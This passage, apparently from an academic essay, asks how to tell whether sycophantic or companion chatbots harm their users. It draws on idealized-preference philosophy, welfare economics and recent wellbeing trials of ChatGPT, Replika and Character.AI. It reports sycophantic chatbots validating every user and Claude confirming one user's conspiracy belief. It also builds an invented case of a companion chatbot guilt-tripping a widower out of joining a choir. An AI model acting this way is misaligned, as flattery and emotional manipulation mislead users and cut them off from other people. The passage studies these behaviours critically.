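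Even when a user owes someone an apology, withholding it may mainly hurt the other person. Suppose a man doesn't invite an old friend to a party, and a chatbot assures him that this was reasonable. The friend never gets an apology. The man may have lost the friendship, but perhaps he was tired of it and feels relieved. A test of manipulation based on harm to the user doesn't count the friend's loss. Counting it wouldn't be paternalistic, but the test would then measure whether the chatbot makes people treat each other badly, and a chatbot could fail it without harming its user. Saying that the man himself is worse off, even though he is content, requires a view about the value of friendship or of seeing one's own faults.

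People may also know what they are getting. Someone who has had a terrible day may want a chatbot to take her side, as a good friend might, and leave the question of fault for later. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that the high ratings might reflect a robust human desire to defer. In the earlier choice experiment, some people picked the sycophantic chatbot because it was easy to talk to. That is an honest reason for wanting comfort, and it doesn't suggest that they mistook comfort for good advice.

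This defence doesn't cover the participants who called a sycophantic model objective. The sycophantic model in the warning experiment had instructions to treat every user's actions as reasonable and justified, so its support was not evidence of whether a user had behaved well. Anyone who took it as evidence made a mistake, even if she had behaved well, and we can say this without taking a view about apologies or friendship.

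### Evidence that could separate the two

Researchers could check whether a user's approval might depend on a false belief about the chatbot by asking her, after the conversation but before any rating, "If you had been in the wrong, would the chatbot have told you?" A user who confidently says yes about a model that sides with everyone is mistaken about it, and her approval may depend on that mistake. A user who says, "No, I just wanted someone on my side," has not made that mistake.

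Researchers could then show each user how the same chatbot responds to the other person's account of the quarrel. If it supports that person just as warmly, the user gets much more specific information about the chatbot than she would from a warning banner. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that their warnings may have failed partly because people didn't think a general warning applied to them. If the user still approves of the chatbot's response after seeing this demonstration, her approval is better evidence than if she had never seen it. The researchers would also have to ask separately whether she still thinks she was right, since people can lose faith in an adviser and keep the opinion it gave them.

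Asking the man what he wants before the conversation would help researchers judge the missing apology. If he says he wants to stay friends, and the chatbot's support makes him less likely to do what would preserve the friendship, the chatbot has worked against his aim. Researchers can call that a harm without deciding how much friendship matters. If he says he wants to feel less guilty, the same conversation has served the aim he chose, though he may have chosen it carelessly.

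Repeated choices would also be evidence. ChatGPT already lets users adjust its warmth and choose a base style such as "Friendly". In a longer trial, people could use accurately labeled comforting and candid versions for a few weeks each, then choose between them at a calm moment. Someone who keeps choosing the comforting version after seeing how her quarrels turned out under both has a considered preference by most standards. If most people switched to the candid version, it would seem that their earlier thumbs-up did not reliably reflect what they wanted.

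None of this would work well for the Claude users who came to believe in a conspiracy. They had seen some of the consequences and still approved, and a debriefing from the company that made the chatbot might seem to them like part of the conspiracy. Any argument that their approval was mistaken has to rest on whether anyone was actually following them.

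## What users would want if they were informed and reasoning well

The Claude users who thought someone was watching them approved of a chatbot that had confirmed it. A harm-based test could ask what they would have thought if they had known that nobody was there. A person's idealized preference is what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoning well, and the test can use it as the standard of her interests. This standard starts from the user's own desires and is meant to remove only her mistakes. If Sugden is right, Thaler and Sunstein needed something like it to justify most of their health nudges. A designer using the "privileged reward" objective also adopts this standard if he chooses a better-informed version of the user as the judge.

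### The fully informed self

The philosopher Richard Brandt gave an influential version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can and at a suitable moment, while nobody tells her what to value. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy and counted a desire as rational if it survives. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Her desire probably wouldn't survive if she vividly pictured the marriage. Missing information can matter as much as false beliefs. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a lonely man who would be much happier with a cat but has never thought of getting one.

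A fully informed person doesn't always need the same things as an ignorant one, though. In an example from a post by crazy88 and a co-author on the online forum LessWrong, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a version of her who already knows has no wish to. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines a version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and no faults in his reasoning about means and ends. What is good for A is whatever A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's actual position.

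Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, which he can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how unappetising Lonnie finds clear liquids and what will happen if Lonnie doesn't drink them, and he would still want Lonnie to drink them. In Railton's view, the facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear liquids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects them. Railton accepts that the results may be unwelcome, since some people might need rather unappealing things to flourish.

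### Correcting a user's mistakes

A researcher could apply the standard to an AI influence as follows:

1. List the false beliefs, missing facts and errors of reasoning that affected what the user chose.
2. Correct them, and leave the rest of her psychology as it is.
3. Work out what the corrected user would want for the actual user, in her actual circumstances.
4. Check whether the influence brought her closer to that than the baseline would have.

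Lonnie would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that recommended milk, but the chatbot would fail this test. The case of the pensioner who wired his savings to a fraudster is also easy to judge, because his only mistake was about who would get the money, and he would have kept it if he had known. Correcting that mistake involves only the weak paternalism that Dworkin describes, which leaves a person's aims alone.

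Dana's case is more difficult. A researcher can tell her about the company's instruction, but she might still not know whether she would rather be calm or have the harder and more interesting life. To advise her well, Dana-Plus would need to know what both years were like.

### Objections to the ideal adviser

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called this approach "unworkable". As crazy88 and the co-author reconstruct it, much of the argument depends on the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them and that living one life can bias a person's experience of another. An adviser who had just lived through Dana's year abroad would bring new tastes to her year at home and might find it dull for that reason.

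Sobel considers an adviser who lives each of a person's possible lives in turn, forgets each one before the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering contentment from an adventurer's point of view may be very different from being content. The process might also drive the adviser mad, or the adviser might see the person's actual, limited life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. And since a person's outlook changes with age, she has a series of ideal advisers, who may disagree.

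The philosopher Connie Rosati objected that the adviser may be too unlike the person she advises. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel, but the woman may have none. If so, she has no more reason to care what the adviser wants than someone who hates chocolate has to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. Rosati also doubted that one adviser could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity. Anyone adaptable enough to do so might have no settled character from which to prefer either.

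In *Against utilitarianism*, gwern replies that Sobel demands too much, because his argument seems to require a judge who never errs, and no way of judging lives could provide one. Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information. A theorist could settle for what the person herself is capable of knowing, or for what she would want when calm and aware of the available information. The LessWrong post suggests simulating many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and letting them vote and bargain. That would let the conflicting advisers reach a decision, but none of them would have lived every life, and somebody would have to choose which versions get a vote.

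These replies defend the standard well enough for many practical purposes. A researcher studying Dana only has to compare two years, not rank every life she could lead. But if the standard doesn't require full information, someone has to decide how much information is enough.

The order of the information could matter too. Railton hopes a researcher could get from A to A+ through a series of small corrections, but he admits this works only if their order makes no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". Dana might decide to stay if she first pictured the lonely winter, and to leave if she first pictured herself doing the job well. Sobel notes in his later paper that organisers of an ice-cream tasting can vary the order of the flavors and have people cleanse their palates in between. Researchers could likewise vary the order of facts. If a user's answer still depended on the order,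 there would be no single idealized preference to report.

### Walter and the choir

In another invented case, Walter, a retired widower, spends most evenings talking to a companion chatbot. A neighbour invites him to join a choir that rehearses twice a week. The chatbot tells him it would miss him, reminds him how tired he was after his niece's wedding, and suggests a film for them to discuss. He turns the neighbour down and continues to enjoy his evenings. Two researchers want to know whether the chatbot harmed him, and both plan to judge this by what Walter would want if he were informed.

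| | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| What informed Walter knows | The company designed the chatbot to discourage rival plans; the choir welcomes beginners | The same facts, plus a vivid sense of six months of each life |
| What stays fixed | His present tastes | His character, including his capacity to acquire new tastes |
| What he realises | He still dislikes small talk and likes his evenings | After some awkward weeks he would love the choir and make two close friends |
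| What he would want for himself | To stay at home | To join the choir |
| Did the chatbot harm him? | No | Yes |

Both idealizations are reasonable. Using the first avoids judging Walter by desires he doesn't have. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, defends a similar restriction, that ideal reasoning must not change a person's fundamental interests. A defender of the second can cite Railton, whose Lonnie-Plus considers both the tastes Lonnie has and those he could acquire. Neither researcher has made a factual mistake, and more data about choirs wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

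The researchers' values can influence their judgment before they reach this disagreement. Suppose Walter says, "I know it's a program, but it's good company." One researcher might call this a mistake about companionship, and another might call it a taste. They also have to choose which facts to give him. They could tell him how many choir members make close friends or how many drop out by Christmas, and a briefing that emphasized either could be accurate. Finally, they have to decide how long he should reflect. He might join the choir out of anger an hour after hearing about the company's design, go back to the chatbot after a week, and miss having friends after a year. Developers' rules that appeal to what users would endorse on reflection leave these same decisions open.

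The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that our desires determine what is good for us should correct those desires. It makes sense to replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong. Enoch therefore suspects that philosophers idealize desires to get the answers they already believe in. Sobel replies that idealizing is meant to give people an accurate idea of what they are choosing between. He adds that nobody who wanted to rig the results would pick a procedure whose results are so hard to know.

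That reply works better for philosophers than for people who test chatbots. A company can try several idealizations on a few pilot cases and keep the one its product passes. Sobel's ice-cream tasting suggests a partial remedy, because its organisers can run it without anyone knowing which answer to hope for. Before they see any verdicts, researchers could likewise publish their list of errors, their briefing and the time allowed for reflection. This would make it harder to adjust the standard to suit a product, but it wouldn't show that the standard was right.

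### Predicting a considered preference

An AI system could in principle estimate what an informed user would want. The LessWrong post discusses coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under this proposal, a powerful AI would act on what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they wished to be. A comment under the post describes how an AI might do this for one person. The AI would build a model that predicts her decisions, separate her beliefs from her values, replace the beliefs with more accurate ones and run the model again. If she were about to drink bleach because she thought it was water, the corrected model would predict that she wants water.

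The bleach case is easy because we already know that the user doesn't want to poison herself. Walter's is harder because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a person's preferences from their mistakes in reasoning. He might stay at home because he has a false belief about choirs or because he loves quiet evenings, and either explanation could fit his past behaviour.

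To validate such a model, researchers could have it predict what particular people will want after a briefing and time to reflect, then brief those people and ask them. The model shouldn't have seen their answers, and researchers should compare its accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers a few weeks later. Good results would show that the model can predict the effects of that briefing and that amount of thought, but not what the same people would want with complete information, because no fully informed person exists to confirm it. A group that deliberates with experts gives researchers considered answers rather than predictions, but somebody still has to choose the experts and the reading.

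The briefing may also change more than a person's beliefs. Railton concedes that making someone better informed could alter the psychology a researcher is trying to measure. If a chatbot delivers the briefing, the briefing is another AI influence on the user's judgement.

### The search for true preferences

Economists face a smaller version of this problem. They traditionally measure people's welfare by their preferences, and assume those preferences are complete (the person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them), transitive (if she prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, she prefers *a* to *c*) and unaffected by irrelevant context. People's preferences often violate these assumptions. Many behavioural economists respond with preference purification, in which they treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Thoma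 describes a method in which economists fit a model of how people exaggerate losses and misjudge probabilities, then remove both effects and treat what remains as the person's welfare.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that people often don't have consistent underlying preferences. In one of their examples, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had just received the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether the first price was too low or the second too high. In another example, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. This doesn't show that choosing an apple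 after lunch expresses their true preference.

Infante and colleagues say that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose wishes economists try to recover. They accept that people make mistakes when the options have an independent ranking, as when someone pays more than necessary for identical electricity, but mugs and Mars bars have no such ranking. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. On this view, an economist can say how someone's preferences should fit together without claiming that a rational agent lives inside her.

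Even so, consistent preferences may not be unique. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, gives the example of someone choosing between three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

She prefers D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute, E to D because it is larger and closer to nature, and C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. These preferences are circular. If rationality requires her to break the circle, she has to reverse at least one of them, but her desires and the theory of rational choice may not be enough to determine which. An economist who picks one for her and calls the result her true welfare commits what Thoma calls the precision fallacy. A researcher would commit the same fallacy by assuming that Dana's concerns for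 security and adventure must yield a definite answer.

### Leaving some verdicts open

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method in 2007 and 2009 that doesn't require a complete ranking. As Thoma explains it, they record what a person chooses from different sets of options under different conditions, such as the order of dishes in a cafeteria. They then discard the choices that are clearly mistakes. In Bernheim's later version, a choice is a mistake if it rests on a description of the options that conflicts with the information available to the chooser, and if she would otherwise have chosen something else. The remaining choices give a partial ranking:

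*x* is unambiguously better than *y* for a person if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

Suppose Walter hesitated for a while before he gave up on the choir, and that each time he could also have watched television:

| When he chose how to spend the evening | His choice |
|---|---|
| Sunday, while planning Tuesday | Choir |
| Tuesday, already in his armchair | Chatbot |
| Thursday, after the chatbot wrote that it had been lonely all day | Chatbot |

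Walter never chose television, so both the choir and the chatbot are unambiguously better for him than television. The researcher should discard Thursday's choice if he believed the message, which the app's own notices contradicted, and would otherwise have gone to the choir. Even then, Tuesday's choice conflicts with Sunday's, so the method doesn't rank the choir and the chatbot. A researcher could rank them by dismissing Tuesday's choice as laziness, but would need good evidence that it was a mistake by Walter's own standards.

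Sugden objected that Bernheim and Rangel also rely on hidden true preferences and merely allow them to be incomplete. Thoma defends their approach by arguing that people start with desires about the features of their options, such as taste, cost and healthiness, and form a preference only when they have to choose. If someone picks the same option in every context, her desires probably favor it clearly. If her choices vary, her desires may be too vague to favor one option, or there may be too little evidence to show which choice was wrong. In either case, Thoma thinks an economist who wants to avoid paternalism should leave the question open.

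A harm-based test could likewise report some influences as neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. That would be more honest than forcing a verdict on Walter, though the developer would still have to decide what to do about him. Bernheim's definition of a mistake would also need to change. Taken literally, it covers only beliefs that conflict with information the user already has, so it would exclude a choice the user made without knowing something the company had successfully hidden. A test of manipulation would have to include facts that the operator withheld.

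Thoma acknowledges that her approach still permits paternalism about means. She asks why we should defer to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, but not to people who are wrong about how to get what they want. Sugden's own alternative counts people as better off when they gain options without losing any, which avoids judging outcomes. It helps little in judging persuasion, since Walter could join the choir just as easily before talking to the chatbot as after.

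### Hausman's rules of thumb

Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, accepts correcting people's choices for false beliefs but rejects searching for their hidden preferences. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. She wanted wine, not poison, so her choice was a mistake by her own preferences. Hausman contrasts her with a friend, a borderline diabetic, who eats two helpings of chocolate mousse and regrets it the next morning. The friend knew what was in the mousse and what it might do to her. She may think that her true self keeps to the diet, but her true self could instead be a lover of good food who hasn't shaken off a strict upbringing.

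Hausman still thinks the second helping was a mistake, because it was likely to harm her. He bases this on a generalization about what is good for most people in her situation, and proposes using such rules of thumb to justify nudges. A cafeteria manager who displays fruit prominently needs to know only that fruit is healthier than mousse, that health is good for people, and that mousse has no other generally important advantage. The manager doesn't have to know what each customer would want after ideal reflection.

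This is openly paternalistic, and Hausman says that Thaler and Sunstein won't like it. It is easier to criticise than an appeal to Walter's ideal self, because anyone can dispute a stated rule such as "people do better with some human company". But the rule may be wrong for Walter, who might be miserable in a choir.

Hausman defends rules of thumb mainly for weak nudges that people can easily ignore, and considers them a questionable basis for coercion. Chatbots don't coerce users, but they can be much harder to resist than a nudge like setting out a bowl of fruit. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot steered far more readers to sponsored books than a search page did. A rule that is good enough for arranging desserts may therefore not justify training a chatbot to persuade widowers to join choirs.

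Using a rule to flag possible harm is less intrusive than using it to steer people. A researcher could treat a chatbot that keeps many users away from other people as a cause for concern, without deciding whether it harmed Walter. The researcher would need evidence that such users typically do worse, and therefore some way to measure how they are doing.

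## Wellbeing and loneliness scales in companion chatbot studies

Psychologists usually measure wellbeing by asking people to rate statements about their lives. Researchers who study companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends, partners or confidants, use such scales to measure loneliness, social contact, dependence and mood. The scales seem well suited to a harm-based test because users don't have to judge the chatbot. Walter, for instance, would only have to report how often he feels left out, and a researcher could compare his answers with those of similar people who don't use a companion chatbot. But the researcher would still have to decide which answers show that he is worse off.

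### From answers to a verdict

The UCLA Loneliness Scale is one of the most widely used measures. Its eight-item version contains statements such as "I lack companionship" and "I feel left out", and people rate how often each applies to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Two statements are positive, so researchers reverse their scores before averaging all eight. A higher average means greater loneliness.

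In a typical trial, participants fill in the scale, the researchers randomly assign them to a chatbot or to some other activity, and everyone fills it in again at the end. The researchers then fit an equation such as

final score = *a* + *b* × group + *c* × starting score

where "group" is 1 for people who had the chatbot and 0 for everyone else. The number *b* estimates the chatbot's average effect on the score. If it is 0.2, chatbot users ended up about 0.2 points lonelier than they would have been in the comparison group.

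Random assignment lets the researchers conclude that the chatbot caused the difference. To conclude that it harmed people, they must also assume that a higher score is worse for those people, that 0.2 points is enough to matter, and that the comparison group is the right baseline. Recruiting more participants would make *b* more precise but wouldn't show whether these assumptions are right. And because *b* is an average, benefits to some users can offset harm to others.

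### What the questions treat as good

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by MIT and OpenAI that used four scales. Whether a change in score counts as harm depends on a belief about what makes a life good, and that belief is different for each scale.

| Scale | Example | What a researcher must believe to call a worse score harm |
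|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | "There is no one I can turn to." | Feeling alone is bad for people |
| Social contact | How many friends the person saw or heard from in the past week | More contact is better, whether or not the person wants it |
| Emotional dependence | "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." | Needing a chatbot is bad, even while it is available |
| Problematic use | "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot." | Growing use is bad, even if it displaces nothing of value |

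The loneliness scale is closest to the user's own point of view, since few people want to feel left out. But it includes "I am an outgoing person", so a contented introvert who answers "never" scores 0.375 points higher than an otherwise identical person who answers "often". Random assignment mostly solves this problem by putting introverts in every group, but it doesn't help with "I can find companionship when I want it". Psychologists wrote the scale decades before people had companion chatbots on their phones, and Walter could truthfully answer "often" because his chatbot is always available. His loneliness score would then fall without another person entering his life. Whether he is less lonely depends on whether a chatbot can be company, which is what his two researchers disagreed about.

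The Lubben Social Network Scale measures social contact by counting the relatives and friends a person hears from, can confide in and could call on for help. It has no question about whether the person wants more of them. If a woman stops taking calls from a brother who shouts at her, her score can fall. A researcher who calls that fall a harm treats human contact as good for her regardless of what she thinks of it.

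Fang and colleagues adapted the dependence scale from one about relationships between people. In those relationships, whether dependence is a problem varies with the circumstances. "I always need my husband to be available" could come from someone who panics whenever he leaves the house, or from someone with Parkinson's disease whom he helps to dress. Needing a chatbot is an extra worry because a company can change it, charge more for it or shut it down. But this is a risk of future loss, which a user who never loses access may never suffer.

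Some of the problematic-use items describe what nearly everyone would call harm, such as losing sleep or giving up activities they used to enjoy. Another item is about trying and failing to cut down, which measures a person's use against her own wishes. But agreeing with "I turn to the chatbot to alleviate feelings of helplessness or anxiety" also raises the score, even though a therapist would be pleased to hear a patient say the same about a breathing exercise.

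### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In Fang and colleagues' trial, 981 American adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics (such as what they were grateful for), non-personal topics (such as budgeting) or topics of their own choice.

Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely and had slightly less contact with other people, with a coefficient of −0.02 for each. A company could cite the drop in loneliness and a critic the drop in human contact, but neither could attribute the change to the chatbot, because every group used one. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays and the time of year could explain both changes.

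The comparisons between groups also give conflicting results about harm. The first two columns of figures below show differences in points on each scale. The last column shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more daily use.

| Measure | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal topics compared with free choice | Heavier daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
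| Contact with people (0–5) | +0.03 (not significant) | No significant effect reported | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

People who discussed personal topics ended up lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot. Researchers would therefore judge personal conversations worse if they measured only loneliness, and better if they measured only dependence. Combining the scales requires deciding how much each should count, which the data can't determine. Dividing each difference by the spread of scores early in the trial gives about 0.04 standard deviations for loneliness, 0.08 for dependence and 0.09 for problematic use, which was also lower. If dependence and problematic use count equally, loneliness would have to count more than four times as much as either for personal topics to come out worse overall.

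These differences are also tiny, and the estimates adjust for how long people talked to the chatbot. The type of voice and the topic both affected that time, so the estimates don't isolate the effect of the random assignment. For example, people with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text.

Heavier use is the only column where all four scales show a worse outcome, but it also has the weakest evidence of cause and effect. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and lonely people may have chosen to talk longer. The same problem affects a survey of Character.AI users by Yutong Zhang and colleagues, who found lower wellbeing among people who used the chatbot mainly for companionship. People with fewer friends were also more likely to use it that way. The correlation could mean that the chatbot lowers wellbeing or that it attracts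 people whose wellbeing is already low.

The sample also limits what the study can show. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, but only 39 per cent completed the study. The average participant talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, and 72 per cent had never used a companion chatbot before. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who spend most of their evenings with one.

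### Replika and the crossword

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, overall social health or how the activity seemed to affect their relationships.

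That result makes large effects from light use unlikely, but it can't rule out small ones. With groups of 78 and 77 people, a trial has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 0.45 standard deviations or larger. The loneliness differences in Fang and colleagues' table are about a tenth of that size.

The groups did differ on one measure, desire for social connection. After one week and again after two, people with Replika scored higher than people with word games by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference had gone by the third week. The scale measures how much people want or need someone to talk to, support and company "right now". A high score might reflect a benefit, if Replika made people keener to socialise, which could lead them to phone a friend, or a harm, if it left them feeling deprived.

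Four weeks after the trial, 62 per cent of the word-game group who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept playing after the study ended, while 22 per cent of the Replika group had kept chatting. Treating continued use as a sign of harmful dependence would make the word games look more dangerous than Replika. Most people would say the players enjoyed the games, so they evidently judge continued use differently depending on the product.

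Guingrich and Graziano also found that participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had helped their social lives more, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. They found no matching link with the social health scale. They write in the abstract that the connection between seeing the chatbot as human and reporting social effects "may be cause for concern". That concern may be justified if people are wrong about how the chatbot affects them or if habits from the app carry over into their friendships, but the participants themselves mostly reported more benefit when the chatbot seemed more human.

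### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues looked for a kind of dependence that would be bad for people partly by their own standards. They borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting to continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys.

In their four-week trial the two did move apart for some people. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their ratings changed over the month:

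| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked the AI more and wanted it more | 45% |
| Liked it less and wanted it more | 23% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 14% |

The researchers describe liking the chatbot less while wanting it more as a sign that dependency is forming. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm, relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, a difference of about four percentage points. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, the difference rose to one extra person in every 11.

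How worrying this is depends on what "wanting" means. The study measured it by agreement with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People can also feel sad when an evening class ends without being addicted to it. "Liking" came from ratings of how likeable and engaging each conversation was. A man could find his weekly calls with his daughter less exciting over time, yet mind more when they end.

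Kirk and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that in a healthy relationship, excitement fades but the bond deepens and brings benefits. Their participants' sense of being understood by the AI instead fell by about 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. People who had talked to relationship-seeking versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, which is a more direct sign of wanting than sadness is. The reply makes the pattern look more like a bad habit than a friendship. It also relies on a view of what relationships are for, though one that most people would accept.

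The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points compared with the cold ones. After a month, however, the researchers found no discernible effect on broader measures of emotional health, which covered depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or social health, which combined loneliness with social contact.

Combining loneliness and social contact into one score can hide opposite effects on them. Kirk and colleagues measured both with the same questionnaires as Fang and colleagues, whose participants became less lonely but saw fewer people. If a chatbot caused both changes, they would partly cancel out in the combined score, which would look like no effect. There is no sign that this happened in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but the combined score alone couldn't reveal it.

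### Harm compared with what?

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to discuss either their own emotional lives or British policy debates. After a month, the emotional group had slightly worse emotional health than the policy group, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional group may have missed an opportunity to feel better, and may not have been directly hurt by the conversations, because it did no worse than people in a separate trial who talked to the AI only once. The policy group did better than those people. The researchers are cautious about this interpretation because they did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

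The trial of personal advice by Luettgau and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. They combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and satisfaction into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed their hobbies. Two to three weeks later the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. The paper's abstract describes this as advice that "temporarily reduced well-being". But the hobby conversations had temporarily raised wellbeing, so people who received advice could score lower than the hobby group without being worse off than before the conversation.

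Even a group with no chatbot would not settle which comparison is right. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares a user's life both with a world in which the companion doesn't exist and with one in which its makers designed it more responsibly. Under the second comparison, a chatbot could improve a lonely man's life and still count as harmful. A comparison can also hide the effect researchers are looking for. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, how close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated conversations, which every group had, than on personalisation.

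Luettgau and colleagues also looked for harm to individuals, which averages can conceal. They used two short questionnaires for depression and anxiety on which clinicians treat a score of 3 or more as a warning sign. They counted people who rose from below 3 to 3 or above, and people who got worse by at least two points. A rise from 2 to 3 meets only the first criterion, and a rise from 0 to 2 meets only the second. On either measure, about 6 to 8 per cent of participants got worse, and the rates were much the same whether they had discussed their problems or their hobbies.

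This is probably the least controversial standard in any of the trials. Hardly anyone thinks depression is good for people, and clinicians chose the thresholds for purposes unrelated to chatbots. A comparison group is still essential. Without one, more than a hundred people who felt worse a few weeks after taking an AI's advice could seem to have been harmed by it, although similar proportions got worse after chatting about gardening or football. However, the result covers only a single 20-minute conversation, and a filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them.

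### What companion users call harm

The scales measure only what researchers chose to ask about. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) instead interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for four months to five years and asked them what had gone wrong.

Interviewees described unsolicited sexual content, safety features that were supposed to protect them but made them feel stigmatised, and distress when a company removed their companion. They largely blamed the design of the platforms and said companies passed responsibility on to users. A wellbeing scale might detect the resulting misery, but none of Fang and colleagues' questions would identify its cause. The dependence scale includes a question about whether losing access to the chatbot would be unbearable, but a "yes" counts as evidence that the user is too attached, whereas the interviewees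 complained about the company that took the companion away.

Eom and colleagues distinguish between ordinary irritation, conditions that might lead to harm, and harm that has already happened, and they put emotional dependency in the second category. Fang and colleagues list dependency among their four main outcomes, alongside loneliness. The difference matters for paternalism because a company that treats dependency as harm has a reason to make a companion colder for a user who is happy with it. A company that treats dependency as a risk could instead warn her, let her export her chat history, or promise notice before changing the model.

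Many interviewees knew about the risks and carried on, setting their own rules to manage them. They wanted neither a ban on companions nor an unregulated market. Their views deserve weight, but Eom and colleagues recruited them through Reddit communities devoted to AI companions and didn't pay them, so the interviewees were mostly reflective people who cared about the subject. People can also report only the harms they notice. Walter would never complain that his chatbot had kept him from making two close friends, because he doesn't know that he would have made them.

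Transcripts can reveal things that users don't mention. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after excluding those that were only role-play. Five annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or leaving important judgements to the AI. They separately recorded harm, defined as bad consequences visible in the conversation.

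The annotators found at least one of the behaviours in 72 histories (63.2 per cent) and harm in 12 (10.5 per cent). At least 60 of the 72 histories with signs of overreliance therefore showed no harm, though some of those users may have suffered harm that never came up in conversation. A test that counted every sign of overreliance as harm would have flagged at least six times as many histories as the annotators found harmful.

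The researchers defined these categories themselves, although the transcripts are in the users' words. Nguyen and colleagues reject a simple limit on intensity because it would require deciding how much emotional support from an AI is too much. They reserve "overreliance" for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. It is fairly easy to justify treating compulsion as a problem, since compulsive users often wish they weren't doing what they're doing. Exclusivity is harder to justify treating as a problem, because a woman who confides only in her sister also has an exclusive source of support, and whether that is bad for her depends on the sister and on what she wants.

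### Facts and values in the same claim

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical hypothesis about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "Companion chatbots reduce wellbeing" is a mixed claim. A trial can establish that a chatbot raised people's scores on the dependence scale, but concluding that it therefore reduced their wellbeing also requires judging that needing a chatbot is bad for them.

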